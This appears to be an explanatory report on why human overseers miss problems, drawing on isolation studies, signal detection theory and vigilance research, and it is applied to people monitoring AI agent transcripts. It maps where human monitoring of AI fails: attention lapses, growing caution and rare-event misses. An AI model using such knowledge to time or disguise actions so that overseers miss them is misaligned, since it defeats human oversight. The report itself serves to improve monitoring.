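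Some evidence suggests that the season itself affects mood. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol*, a study of a year in Antarctica, found higher depression and anxiety scores in midwinter than in summer. At the Australian stations, some people had arrived just before winter and others had already been there all summer, so the effect of the season could be separated from that of time away. Sletten and colleagues compared 14 of the new arrivals with 17 of those who had stayed on. Those who had stayed on had less energy, more fatigue and worse mood in the same winter, which suggests that time away matters as well as darkness. The groups were small, and people who sign up for a longer stay may differ in other ways.

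### The third-quarter phenomenon

In 1991, Bechtel and Berning proposed that people in isolation feel worst in the third quarter of their stay, however long the stay is. According to *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions*, the reasoning is that just after the midpoint the novelty has gone and a long stretch still lies ahead, whereas in the final quarter people know the end is near. If this were true of overseers, managers could predict the low point of any tour with a fixed end date and rotate people before it.

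The best test so far contradicted the idea that mood slumps in the third quarter of a mission. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (Hawkes and Norris, 2017) combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants and found that negative mood was worse at the start of an Antarctic stay than at the end, for both summer and winter personnel. Negative mood did not peak in August and September, the third quarter of the stay. Sletten and colleagues also found no third-quarter slump at the Australian stations.

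Basner and colleagues did not find one in any of their Mars-500 measures either. In the table above, tiredness and unhappiness were highest in the second quarter, when vigour was lowest, and confusion was highest in the fourth. Depressive symptoms averaged highest in the third quarter, but they were almost as high in the fourth, and most of the increase came from one man, crew member e. He reported some symptoms in 93% of weeks, but they were rarely strong enough to count as even mild depression.

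Crew member e may also have been more candid than the others. Before the mission, the men took a questionnaire that measures how far people exaggerate their good qualities, and he scored 25 out of 100 while the others scored between 56 and 81. Three of the others reported no depressive symptoms in 74 weeks. Mood ratings from people who know their employers or mission managers are interested in their answers may miss a good deal of unhappiness in any quarter of a mission.

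Wang and colleagues studied the same six men and concluded, on thinner evidence, that the crew's adaptation was "similar to the third-quarter phenomenon". They gave the crew a mood questionnaire on only eight days, and the change in overall mood was not statistically significant. Vigour varied significantly over the mission, but no two test days differed reliably. Two hormones linked to stress and mood rose around the time of the landing, when the crew reported high energy.

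The log fits the theory better. According to Wang and colleagues, the men found it hard to settle and sleep well once they realised that almost half the mission remained. But the wrist monitors show that average sleep increased between the second and third quarters, except for crew member f, whose insomnia was getting worse. The months after the landing may well have felt like the worst of the mission, but at least one remembered symptom, poor sleep, does not match the recordings for the crew as a whole.

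The idea of a third-quarter slump survives partly because some people do have one. *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* (Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova, 2021) concludes that it happens to some people but is not typical of space missions or simulations. The paper suggests several reasons why studies disagree, including the crew's personalities and training, the methods used and the events of each mission. People may also report a slump because they think the researchers expect one.

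The timing of seasons and mission events can also produce a low point in the third quarter. At Concordia the third quarter coincides with midwinter, so the dip that Sandal and colleagues found could look like a third-quarter slump even if darkness caused it. A simulated trip to Mars has its most exciting event, the landing, in the middle, and whatever follows is likely to be an anticlimax. The same crew might have had its low point at a different time if the landing had come in month three.

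The claim has also become looser. *The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel*, a review, proposes that the discomfort often comes in the second half of a stay, usually in the third quarter but sometimes lasting into the fourth. If each quarter were equally likely to be the worst, the original claim would be right by chance one time in four, and a version that accepts either of the last two quarters would be right half the time. The theory therefore gives managers very little reason to rotate staff at the halfway point.

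### CHAPEA

NASA has since run two year-long simulations of its own, called Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA). The second lasted 378 days, from 19 October 2025 to 31 October 2026. Four volunteers lived in a 3D-printed habitat of 158 square metres in Houston. They had no windows, no sounds from the outside world and no real-time calls with family and friends (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*).

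*NASA Sealed 4 People Inside A Windowless Mars Simulation For 378 Days* (Hale, 2026) describes a routine of maintenance, exercise, gardening and simulated walks on Mars. Messages took up to 22 minutes each way, and for two weeks the crew had no contact with the outside. They formed a band in their spare time. In *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* (Kluger, 2026), the commander, Ross Elder, says that even a thumbs-up emoji could delay a message by another four minutes.

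In their reported comments on leaving, the crew said little about monotony, but they were speaking at a welcoming ceremony, where no one would expect them to dwell on boredom. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, came closest when she described the four as "living in captivity of our own free will", according to The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026). Her other quoted remarks, and Elder's, were about the future of space exploration.

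Measurements would be more useful, but neither Hale nor The Straits Times reports any. NASA planned two weeks of evaluation and debriefing after the crew came out. According to an interview about the first mission, Texas Standard's *Back on 'Earth'*, the planners designed three very similar year-long missions to separate the quirks of one crew from the problems everyone faces in such a place. Three crews of four would total only 12 people, but that is twice as many as in Mars-500.

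## How do small isolated groups break down?

A crew member who notices something wrong often cannot fix it alone. They have to warn the rest of the crew, and sometimes managers outside, and the warning can get lost even if everyone is alert. Studies of isolated groups have mostly recorded quarrels, friendships and messages to mission control rather than warnings, but all three affect whether a warning gets through.

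Bell, Brown and Mitchell's 2019 systematic review is the broadest attempt to quantify this. They found 72 sources with usable data on teams that lived and worked together, mostly in polar stations and simulated spacecraft, with some military units and fire crews for comparison. Sixty-one of the sources covered fewer than five teams each, too few to calculate correlations across teams. For those, the researchers plotted the results over time and looked for patterns.

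Only four sources tracked conflict over time, covering eight teams, including Mars-500. All eight had reported at least one conflict, either inside the team or with mission control, by the time their missions were 40% over, which in these data meant at least 90 days. Otherwise the teams varied, with some quarrelling early and others late, though none reported more than six conflicts a month with either its own members or mission control.

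Efficiency held steady in three of the five teams tested on the Homeostat, a computer task that a team can solve only if all its members coordinate under time pressure. One of the exceptions, the crew of a simulation called HUBES, became steadily less efficient. *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation* (2001) reports that the crew's three members, who spent 135 days in a mock-up of the Mir space station, competed over leadership at the start. Around the middle they grew less close and more aggressive towards mission control, and in the final weeks they quarrelled openly and excluded one member.

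Crews on longer missions spent less social time together, but the comparison was between laboratory stays of 6 to 12 days and three missions of 268 to 520 days. People who will be home within two weeks may have less reason to avoid one another.

In the review, closer teams of firefighters and special forces tended to do better work, but the review could not establish whether closeness helps or harms isolated crews. One of its few estimates for these crews came from Antarctic stations, where people rated how compatible they were and how much their station had achieved. The estimated correlation was −0.10, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between −0.46 and 0.28. That range includes anything from a substantial harmful link to a moderate helpful one.

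The range is so wide because there were few teams, even though the researchers stabilized each estimate by combining it with results from ordinary work teams. Other studies of isolated groups measured performance differently, by laboratory task scores or supervisors' ratings, so they could not narrow the range much. Almost all the research was also correlational, so even a strong link would not show whether closeness improves the work or success makes people like each other.

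### Conflict in Mars-500

Once a week, each man in Mars-500 answered a short questionnaire about whether he had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control that day or in the previous seven days, without having to name the other person. Basner and colleagues counted 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 within the crew. These figures count weekly reports, so a dispute with controllers that lasted three weeks could count three times, and several disputes in one week would count only once.

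Two men reported 85% of the conflicts. Crew member e, who had most of the depressive symptoms, reported 51%, and crew member f, who had insomnia and made most of the errors on the reaction test, reported 34%. The other four men together reported about seven conflicts in 17 months. Crew members e and f also gave the highest ratings for stress and physical exhaustion. Conflict may have worn them down, or being tired and unhappy may have made them more likely to see a disagreement as a conflict.

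Crew members e and f may also have been more willing to admit to conflicts. Crew member e scored unusually low for exaggerating his good qualities, which suggests that some of his crewmates may have had similar disputes and not reported them. But this explanation does not work for crew member f, who tied for the highest score in the crew and still reported a third of the conflicts. A single questionnaire taken before the mission is a poor guide to how frank someone will be a year later.

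The split between 41 reported conflicts with mission control and 8 between crew members may also be misleading. A man who reports a conflict with "another crew member" implicates one of the five people he lives with, whereas mission control is a large and distant group. The 8 is therefore more likely than the 41 to be an undercount.

Some of the 41 may have begun inside the crew. Spaceflight Now quotes Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist who studied crews on Mir, as saying that people who cannot deal with tension in a small group direct it at outsiders, which he calls displacement. The HUBES crew fits this description, since it turned on mission control as its own members drifted apart.

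In *The main phenomena of space crews' communication as a rationale*, Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2023) also think displacement is common. They analysed what 15 Russian cosmonauts said to mission control during missions to the International Space Station. On days with a heavy workload, the cosmonauts expressed negative emotions five times as often as on ordinary days, and confronted the controllers more than four times as often. But there is more to argue about on a heavy day, so the figures do not show that the cosmonauts were taking out anger about something else on the controllers.

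Crews sometimes had good reason to be frustrated with mission control. According to Popular Science's *What astronaut diaries tell us about the perils of a mission*, the astronaut Clayton Anderson and two crewmates each removed and refitted the same door, with its 44 fasteners, for different chores on the same day. Anderson wondered why mission control had not scheduled all the jobs for while the door was off. After another irritation, he stopped all but essential communication.

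In Mars-500, conflicts between the crew and mission control peaked around the simulated landing, when they had the most to settle. The crew reported 23 conflicts in the months before the landing and 12 in the months after. Relations may have improved, or the crew may have had fewer occasions to disagree because they dealt with mission control less.

### Psychological closing

Russian researchers have described crews withdrawing from outsiders in this way since at least the 1990s. *The dynamics of communicative interaction of the crew with outside parties* (1997) reports that a small isolated group develops "closing" and "internal censorship". Its members communicate less, cover fewer topics and prefer to deal with certain people outside. In the three simulations for which Bell, Brown and Mitchell had figures, the commander's daily written report to mission control got shorter over the mission.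 Spoken conversations did not consistently get shorter.

The most detailed figures come from SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated flight to the Moon in the same Moscow modules as Mars-500. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) studied its crew of three women and three men in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*. The crew could speak to mission control by phone only in the first and last ten days. There were 320 calls in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total, and 34 in the last ten, lasting an hour and 17 minutes. The total fell because there were fewer calls, which still averaged about two minutes each.

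In between, every message took five minutes to arrive. The crew sent 200 video messages in the first week and between 115 and 120 a week towards the end. They also mentioned problems less often and made fewer requests, though contact rose briefly around the simulated landing.

Supolkina and colleagues interpret the decline partly as healthy adaptation. New crews have a lot of questions, and after three months they know the equipment. Supolkina and colleagues also note that a simulation involves more routine work and less technical maintenance than a real spacecraft, so its crew needs less help from specialists on the ground. The Mars-500 crew had also learned that they could solve problems themselves without harming the mission.

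But closing also caused trouble in Mars-500. The crew told mission control less about their needs and problems and made more decisions on their own, so the controllers sometimes didn't understand the situation on board well enough to make good decisions. These problems got worse during and after a period when the simulation cut off all communication. Each side began to act on assumptions about the other, and both became less satisfied with their contact.

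A crew can close itself off without falling apart. As the SIRIUS-19 crew told outsiders less, a measure of its cohesion at work rose from 0.56 to 0.67. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a crew has fewer problems or is just mentioning fewer of them.

### Cliques and core groups

Members of larger crews can also close themselves off from one another. In *On the Ice*, Palinkas compares three crews that wintered at the American South Pole station between 1992 and 1994. The researchers asked people to sort their crewmates into groups, then used the answers to map the groups within each crew.

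One crew had split into three cliques of five, known as "Biomed", "Library" and "Bar" after the places where they spent their free time. Six other people belonged to no clique. A second crew had a core of 16 who saw themselves as a single group, five people with close ties to the core and six who kept more to themselves. The third crew had one fairly united group that contained recognisable subgroups.

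Throughout the winter, the crew with cliques reported more tension, depression and anger than the crew with a core. The mixed crew was in between. Palinkas also reports more fatigue and confusion in the crew with cliques.

The comparison covers only three crews, one of each type, so an unpopular manager or a run of bad news from home in one of those winters could have produced the same pattern. The misery may also have come first, since unhappy people may retreat into small circles. The finding is a reason to look at how a crew divides up, but not to expect that merging its cliques would make everyone happier.

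The person in difficulty is also not necessarily the loner. In an earlier study of a winter crew at McMurdo, the largest American station, people with low scores for emotional stability and job performance were not socially isolated. The pattern in Mars-500 seemed different. When researchers asked the men afterwards which two crewmates they had communicated with most, only one named crew member f, nobody named crew member a, and most named c or d, the two men who had coped best. Crew member a's daytime naps probably explain part of this.

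### SFINCSS-99

The conflicts in Mars-500 never became serious enough for anyone to leave. An earlier simulation in Moscow, SFINCSS-99, went worse. According to *Gleaning from Diaries in Long-Duration Isolation* (Kass and Kass, 2025), four Russians stayed for 240 days, and two international crews of four entered the complex one after the other for 110 days each. Unlike the Mars-500 crew, the three groups did not know each other beforehand and had not trained together.

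The second international crew had one member each from Russia, Austria, Japan and Canada. The Canadian, Judith Lapierre, was the only woman among the eight people then inside. According to McGill Reporter's *Tales from the fishbowl*, a Russian participant pulled her out of view of the observation cameras at a party on New Year's Eve 1999 and forcibly kissed her. The Washington Times (2000) reported that Lapierre described herself as a victim of sexual violence, while Russian participants called the kiss a gallant gesture of affection.

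One of Lapierre's crewmates left on day 63, probably because of the conflict at the party, according to Basner and colleagues. The incident caused tension between the two crews. Her crew's efficiency on the Homeostat dropped sharply at around the same time, then climbed for the rest of the simulation. The crew had not yet settled who did what in the task, which may also have contributed to the drop.

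Continuous observation did not settle what had happened because the cameras had not covered it. People outside had to rely on accounts from those inside, who disagreed about whether anything serious had happened.

A tick-box questionnaire could easily have recorded the whole episode as one conflict with another crew member. The SFINCSS-99 participants said they expressed themselves better in diaries and post-mission interviews than in structured questionnaires. Kass and Kass suggest that ground staff could use diaries to intervene, although a diary helps only if someone reads it in time and the writer still dares to be frank.

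### SANAE IV

In early 2025, nine people began a stay of about 13 months at SANAE IV, a South African base in Antarctica more than 4,000 kilometres from home. When their ship left on 1 February, the environment ministry believed all was in order. On 27 February, the ministry received its first report of an assault.

Most public information comes from BBC's *Scientists at Antarctic base rocked by alleged assault* and other news reports in March. A team member described "deeply disturbing behaviour" by a colleague and an "environment of fear" in an email. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats*, citing South Africa's Sunday Times, reports that the team member also wrote that the man had attacked the base leader and made threats. A government spokesperson confirmed to the BBC that there had been an assault and said it arose from a dispute over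 a weather-dependent task that required a schedule change.

The ministry responded by mediating almost daily. It also investigated allegations of sexual harassment but denied reports of a sexual assault. The accused man underwent further psychological evaluation and wrote an apology to the victim. *Fear in Antarctic base as research team member is accused of assault* (Princewill, 2025) reported that officials had no plans to bring anyone home.

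Everyone on the team had passed background checks, reference checks, a medical assessment and a psychometric evaluation. The trouble came within four weeks of departure, so months of monotony cannot have caused it. A manager who expected groups to deteriorate slowly, or to reach a low point in the third quarter of a mission, would have started watching for trouble too late.

The warning got out because someone wrote an email and the base had a working connection. It might not have if the team had to report through its leader, who was allegedly the person attacked. This is an inference, since the news reports do not describe the base's reporting rules.

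### How a warning could get lost

None of these studies followed a warning through a crew to see where it stopped. Suppose a crew member hears a pump making an odd noise that an engineer at mission control would recognise as the start of a failure. The table lists what researchers or reporters have recorded, and its last column gives the inferred steps that would still have to follow for the engineer never to act.

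| Pattern | Recorded in isolated crews | Inferred steps to a lost warning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with mission control | Crew members resent controllers and sometimes avoid talking to them. | He expects a lecture or extra work, so he puts off the call. When he does mention the noise, controllers take it for another complaint. |
| Psychological closing | Crews mention fewer problems and decide more for themselves. | The crew treats the noise as something it can handle and leaves it out of the daily report. The controllers read the short report as good news. |
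| Cliques | People spend their free time in separate subgroups. | He tells his friends, none of whom knows about pumps. The mechanic, who belongs to another clique, never hears of it. |
| Disputed accounts | Two sides describe the same event to outsiders in incompatible ways. | A crewmate insists that the pump always sounds like that. Managers wait for the two to agree, and nobody inspects it. |

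Some evidence supports the inferred steps. *Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Verhoeven, Kramer and Shuffler, 2022) reports interviews with ten current and former NASA personnel, including astronauts and flight controllers. Some people had withheld information because they distrusted other teams. One interviewee described astronauts who hid injuries to keep their place on a mission. Another thought that NASA's steep hierarchy discouraged people from disagreeing with managers, and that this had been a problem in two major accidents. These are recollections that the interviewers wrote down in notes but did not record, and they do not show how often people kept quiet.

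The step in which a person tells nobody outside their own circle is harder to document. South Pole crew members asked one another for less advice as the winter went on, and gave less of it. Palinkas thinks they were reluctant to lean on each other partly because everyone was under the same strain. But he did not measure advice about technical problems specifically, and people who no longer mention a bad mood might still mention a strange noise.

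People also keep quiet when a warning would expose something they have done. Palinkas writes that a few members of the search-and-rescue team at McMurdo went up a nearby volcano for a weekend and told nobody, because the trip broke safety rules. Bad weather then delayed their return. If they had been injured, the people at the station would not have known where to look, and the most qualified rescuers would have been among the missing. When they got back, the rest of the station shunned them. That may have discouraged others from making the same trip, but it may also have taught them to be more careful about hiding it.

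A warning can get lost even when nobody is hostile or afraid. One person Verhoeven and colleagues interviewed warned that two teams may each leave a task to the other out of politeness, so nobody does it. In the pump example, the mechanic and the engineer might both have heard about the noise and each assumed the other was dealing with it.

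## Why does attention fade during a single watch?

People may start to get worse at noticing problems within the first half-hour of a watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals or take longer to respond as a watch goes on. The Psychomotor Vigilance Test, which polar and space crews took, covers only part of the problem. It measures quick reactions, which some researchers treat as a separate kind of vigilance from detecting rare events over a long period, according to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025).

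### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

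Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white clock face one step a second, and had to report the occasional jump of two steps. According to Arrabito, Abel and Lam's *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, the pointer made 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour watch, between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart. That is about one double jump in every 150 movements.

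Accuracy had dropped by about 10% after the first half-hour, and it fell more gradually over the remaining three half-hours. Similar experiments in other laboratories found much the same pattern of decline, though overall accuracy differed. In three of these experiments shown in the 2025 review, volunteers detected between 67% and 85% of signals at the start and between just over 50% and about 75% at the end.

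In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how Mackworth also tried changing the conditions. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after 30 minutes recovered completely. A second group had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock, and they did worse overall until the message came. It arrived after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They had been told to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

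Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies and was more skeptical of the decrement than most researchers. He concluded that the true loss of attention was small and that essentially all of it occurred in about the first 35 minutes. People lost more when the signal was a movement, as in Mackworth's test, and he attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. He called the decrement "more presumed than established" and complained that most experimenters gave their volunteers little practice and tested them only once or twice.

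### Which tasks make it worse

The pace of the task, which researchers call the event rate, probably matters most. It is the number of things a person has to inspect per minute, whether or not any of them is a signal. At a fast event rate, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually falls more steeply during the watch, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. Irregular timing also hurts performance, because people can no longer rest briefly between events.

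People detect more signals, and perform more steadily, when the signals are louder or brighter. Leaving a signal visible for longer also helps, up to about four seconds. People do worse when they don't know when or where a signal will appear. They generally do better at listening tasks than at watching ones, partly because it's easier to look away from a screen than to avoid hearing a sound.

Memory also affects how well people sustain attention. Some tasks present all the necessary information at once, such as listening for a tone inside a burst of noise. In others, people have to compare each event with a standard they remember, for example to notice that a tone is slightly louder than usual. The second kind is harder to sustain when events come quickly. Reading an AI agent's transcripts is similar, because the reader judges each action against their memory of what the agent normally does.

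The evidence on complexity is mixed. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline. Those people still missed many signals, but they missed them throughout the watch, much as crew member f did in Mars-500.

### Missing a signal or declining to report it

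Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them apart from harmless events, or may tell them apart as well as before but have become less willing to report them. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits.

Suppose an overseer reads transcripts and mentally gives each one a suspicion score. Scores for harmless transcripts form a bell curve around a low average, and scores for transcripts of serious events form another around a higher average. The curves overlap because some harmless transcripts look alarming and some serious ones look ordinary. The overseer settles on a cutoff and reports every transcript that scores above it.

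Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the distance from the point halfway between the averages to the cutoff. A positive c means the overseer leans towards not reporting.

We can't observe the suspicion scores directly, but we can calculate both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F if the two curves are normal and equally wide. The function z converts a proportion into a standard normal score. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of a normal curve lies below its average, and z(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

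Put the average for harmless transcripts at 0 and the cutoff at k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve above k, which means that z(F) = −k. The curve for serious events is the same shape but centred on d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The halfway point is at d′/2, so c is k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′ gives:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

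Now suppose that the overseer's hit rate falls from 90% to 75% during a watch, while the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%.

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 5% | 2% |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.674 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The overseer now misses two and a half times as many serious events, mainly because they have become more reluctant to report. The change in criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate to 78%, while the slight drop in sensitivity alone would have lowered it to 88%.

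Instructions can change that reluctance. In a simulated sonar task that Arrabito and colleagues describe, volunteers detected substantially more signals in sessions where they had to report anything that resembled a target than in sessions where they had to be certain before reporting one.

The formulas need more signals than real overseers usually get. With only four incidents to catch, as at Anthropic, the hit rate can take only five values, and the calculated sensitivity would be infinite for a team that caught all four.

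### Does sensitivity fall at all?

Two teams applied the theory to vigilance in 1963 and reached different conclusions about whether sensitivity falls during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious but no less sensitive. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose volunteers looked for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity did fall.

Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile them in 1979. He played people 15 or 30 sounds a minute and asked them to listen either for a tone hidden in noise or for a tone slightly louder than the standard one. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and speed, which suggests that people grew more cautious. Sensitivity declined only when people had to remember the standard tone and the sounds came at the faster rate.

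In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Their results suggested that the loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. It appeared in the great majority of conditions, including many with slower or simpler tasks.

Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. People in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more cautious, only their hit rate has room to fall. The formulas then show a loss of sensitivity even if there isn't one. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in words for other animals as lures. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed every response. When they compared only the targets with the lures, which people mistook for targets more often than other words, the loss disappeared, but people still became more cautious.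 The 2025 review supports critics' complaint that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older research.

More recent studies try to get around the problem by varying signal strength and plotting how often people respond at each level. People who stop paying attention sometimes miss even obvious signals, so the plot can reveal lapses as well as caution and lost sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults and found all three. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people and found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

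In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 participants judged the distance between pairs of dots hidden in visual noise, 40 times a minute, in conditions meant to bring out a loss of sensitivity. They became more cautious and lapsed more often, but the analysis found decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis also traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered replication and attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses. Sensitivity may still fall in some very demanding tasks, but this loss now looks like the smaller part of the problem.

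### Rival explanations

Signal detection theory describes how performance changes but doesn't explain why. One explanation for the growing caution is that people start a watch expecting too many signals and then correct themselves. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this. People at first reported more signals than there were, and the number of reports then fell towards the true figure. The overseer in the worked example would fit this pattern, going from nearly 60 reports to fewer than 30 when 10 of 1,000 transcripts contained serious events. But expectations don't seem to be the full explanation, because Mackworth's danger-zone warning told people to expect more signals and didn't help.

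The most popular explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the theories, cites several studies in which performance fell more over time on harder tasks. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports that people's performance declined significantly when they had to remember both words and locations, compared with tasks that required only one. People also rate vigilance tasks as more mentally demanding the longer they go on.

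The effect of Mackworth's telephone message is hard to explain with this theory. The message gave people no rest, yet they improved immediately. That would be unlikely if they had run out of resources. The 356-person experiment is also hard to explain, because people with fewer resources should have become worse at telling signals from noise.

Underload theories assume the opposite, that the work is too dull to hold anyone's attention. In one version, people slip into responding automatically. In another, they keep thinking, but about other things, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* explains. If boredom is the cause, a reason to care should help, and *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline. But if boredom alone were the cause, harder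 tasks should hold people's attention better, and they often produce a steeper decline.

A related theory is that people choose where to direct their attention. Watching an empty screen keeps them from thinking about something more rewarding, and the longer the screen stays empty, the less worthwhile watching seems. Paying people makes watching more worthwhile, so the reward experiment supports this theory as well. It is harder to explain why the radar crews missed enemy submarines, since they had a very strong reason to keep watching.

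Resource-control theory combines parts of these accounts. In this theory, people keep the same mental capacity but gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* supports this with evidence that people's control over their attention declined along with their vigilance. Both could decline for some other reason, such as general tiredness.

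### Modelling lapses

Lapses are easier to measure than to explain, because a distraction, a daydream or a few seconds of sleep can all cause one. McCarley's group has built computational models that at least estimate how often lapses happen and how much they matter. In *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), McCarley criticises the depletion theory as "qualitative and vague". A computational model is easier to prove wrong because it makes numerical predictions.

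In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley applied a model of this kind to a task that resembles AI oversight more than Mackworth's clock does. They asked volunteers to imagine they were cybersecurity officers monitoring four servers. Every 1.5 seconds, a new number appeared for each server, showing its activity. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with a lot of overlap. The volunteers pressed the space bar when they thought the numbers were malicious, which was the case in one update out of five.

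The model treats each decision as coming from one of two states. An attentive person estimates the average of the four numbers, with some error, and compares it with a cutoff. An inattentive person guesses. The chance of pressing the bar is:

P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ[(R − κ)/τ] + φ × π

Here φ is the lapse rate, R is the true average of the four numbers, κ is the cutoff, τ is the typical size of the person's error, and π is the chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse. Φ, the inverse of z, turns a standard normal score back into a proportion.

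Among 180 people on a 12-minute watch, the lapse rate rose from about 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four. People also became less likely to guess "malicious" when they lapsed. But their estimates of the averages became more accurate, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The increase in lapses was real but too small to lower the hit rate much, and the better estimates partly offset it.

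That result should reassure managers only a little, because twelve minutes is a short watch and an attack every seven or eight seconds gives people plenty to do. Shalev also considers it an open question whether a decline over a few minutes is the same phenomenon as one over an hour.

Attention may fade for more than one reason. In *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks*, Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025) found that hit rates fell while people responded faster and correctly dismissed more of the harmless events. Tired people would normally slow down, so the researchers suggest a mixture of fatigue, learned strategy and fading memory. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) note that researchers still have no consensus on the cause.

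### Is the decrement a product of bad design?

Peter Hancock, who studies how people work with machines, argues that badly designed tasks largely create the decrement. On this view, the fault lies with whoever expected a person to keep watching a dull, unhelpful display. Mackworth's definition is compatible with this argument, since it describes a deterioration "resulting from adverse working conditions" (quoted in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*).

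Much of the laboratory evidence fits this explanation. Experimenters use faint signals, a relentless pace and no feedback, and the decline in performance often shrinks when they change any of these. In one experiment, people practised over several hundred trials until they could detect the signals automatically, and then performed steadily throughout the watch.

Studies of other species suggest that task design is not the only cause. Jumping spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while people's rate on a comparable task fell from about 80% to 70%. Rats also show a decrement, but dolphins, which can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours. Hancock could still reply that the experimental task was badly designed for spiders.

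There is less evidence from real jobs than the long list of affected occupations suggests. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and airport baggage screening among the settings where the decrement occurs. Wartime radar records showed a decline before Mackworth built his clock. But a 2007 review by Arrabito and colleagues found only a few published studies that had applied laboratory findings to real tasks. One of the review's examples of a decline in a work-like task came from a flight simulation.

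One reason is that an experimenter knows how many signals there were, and an employer usually doesn't. Sonar operators may go days or weeks without a target, and Arrabito and colleagues state that no data on their detection performance are available. If an operator misses a submarine, there may be no record that it was there. Workers also have more practice than most volunteers in experiments, and many can talk, move about or do other tasks.

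The decrement likely occurs in some real jobs, but its size probably depends heavily on the job. Reviewers who read flagged transcripts can set their own pace and reread anything that looks odd, so they should be less affected than Mackworth's volunteers. Safety drivers and users who watch an agent's commands scroll past in real time have no such control.

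## Why do people miss rare failures in systems they have learned to trust?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Because of it, reviewers may miss rare failures even when they set their own pace. In most vigilance experiments, the signal appears only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport screeners and radiologists can study an image for as long as they choose, yet they still miss rare targets.

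### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. The volunteers raised almost no false alarms, but they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did (reported in Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013, *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*).

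One reason is that people stop looking too soon. After a long run of bags without threats, a security screener's quick decisions to clear a bag have nearly always been right. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that eye-tracking studies support this, since people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

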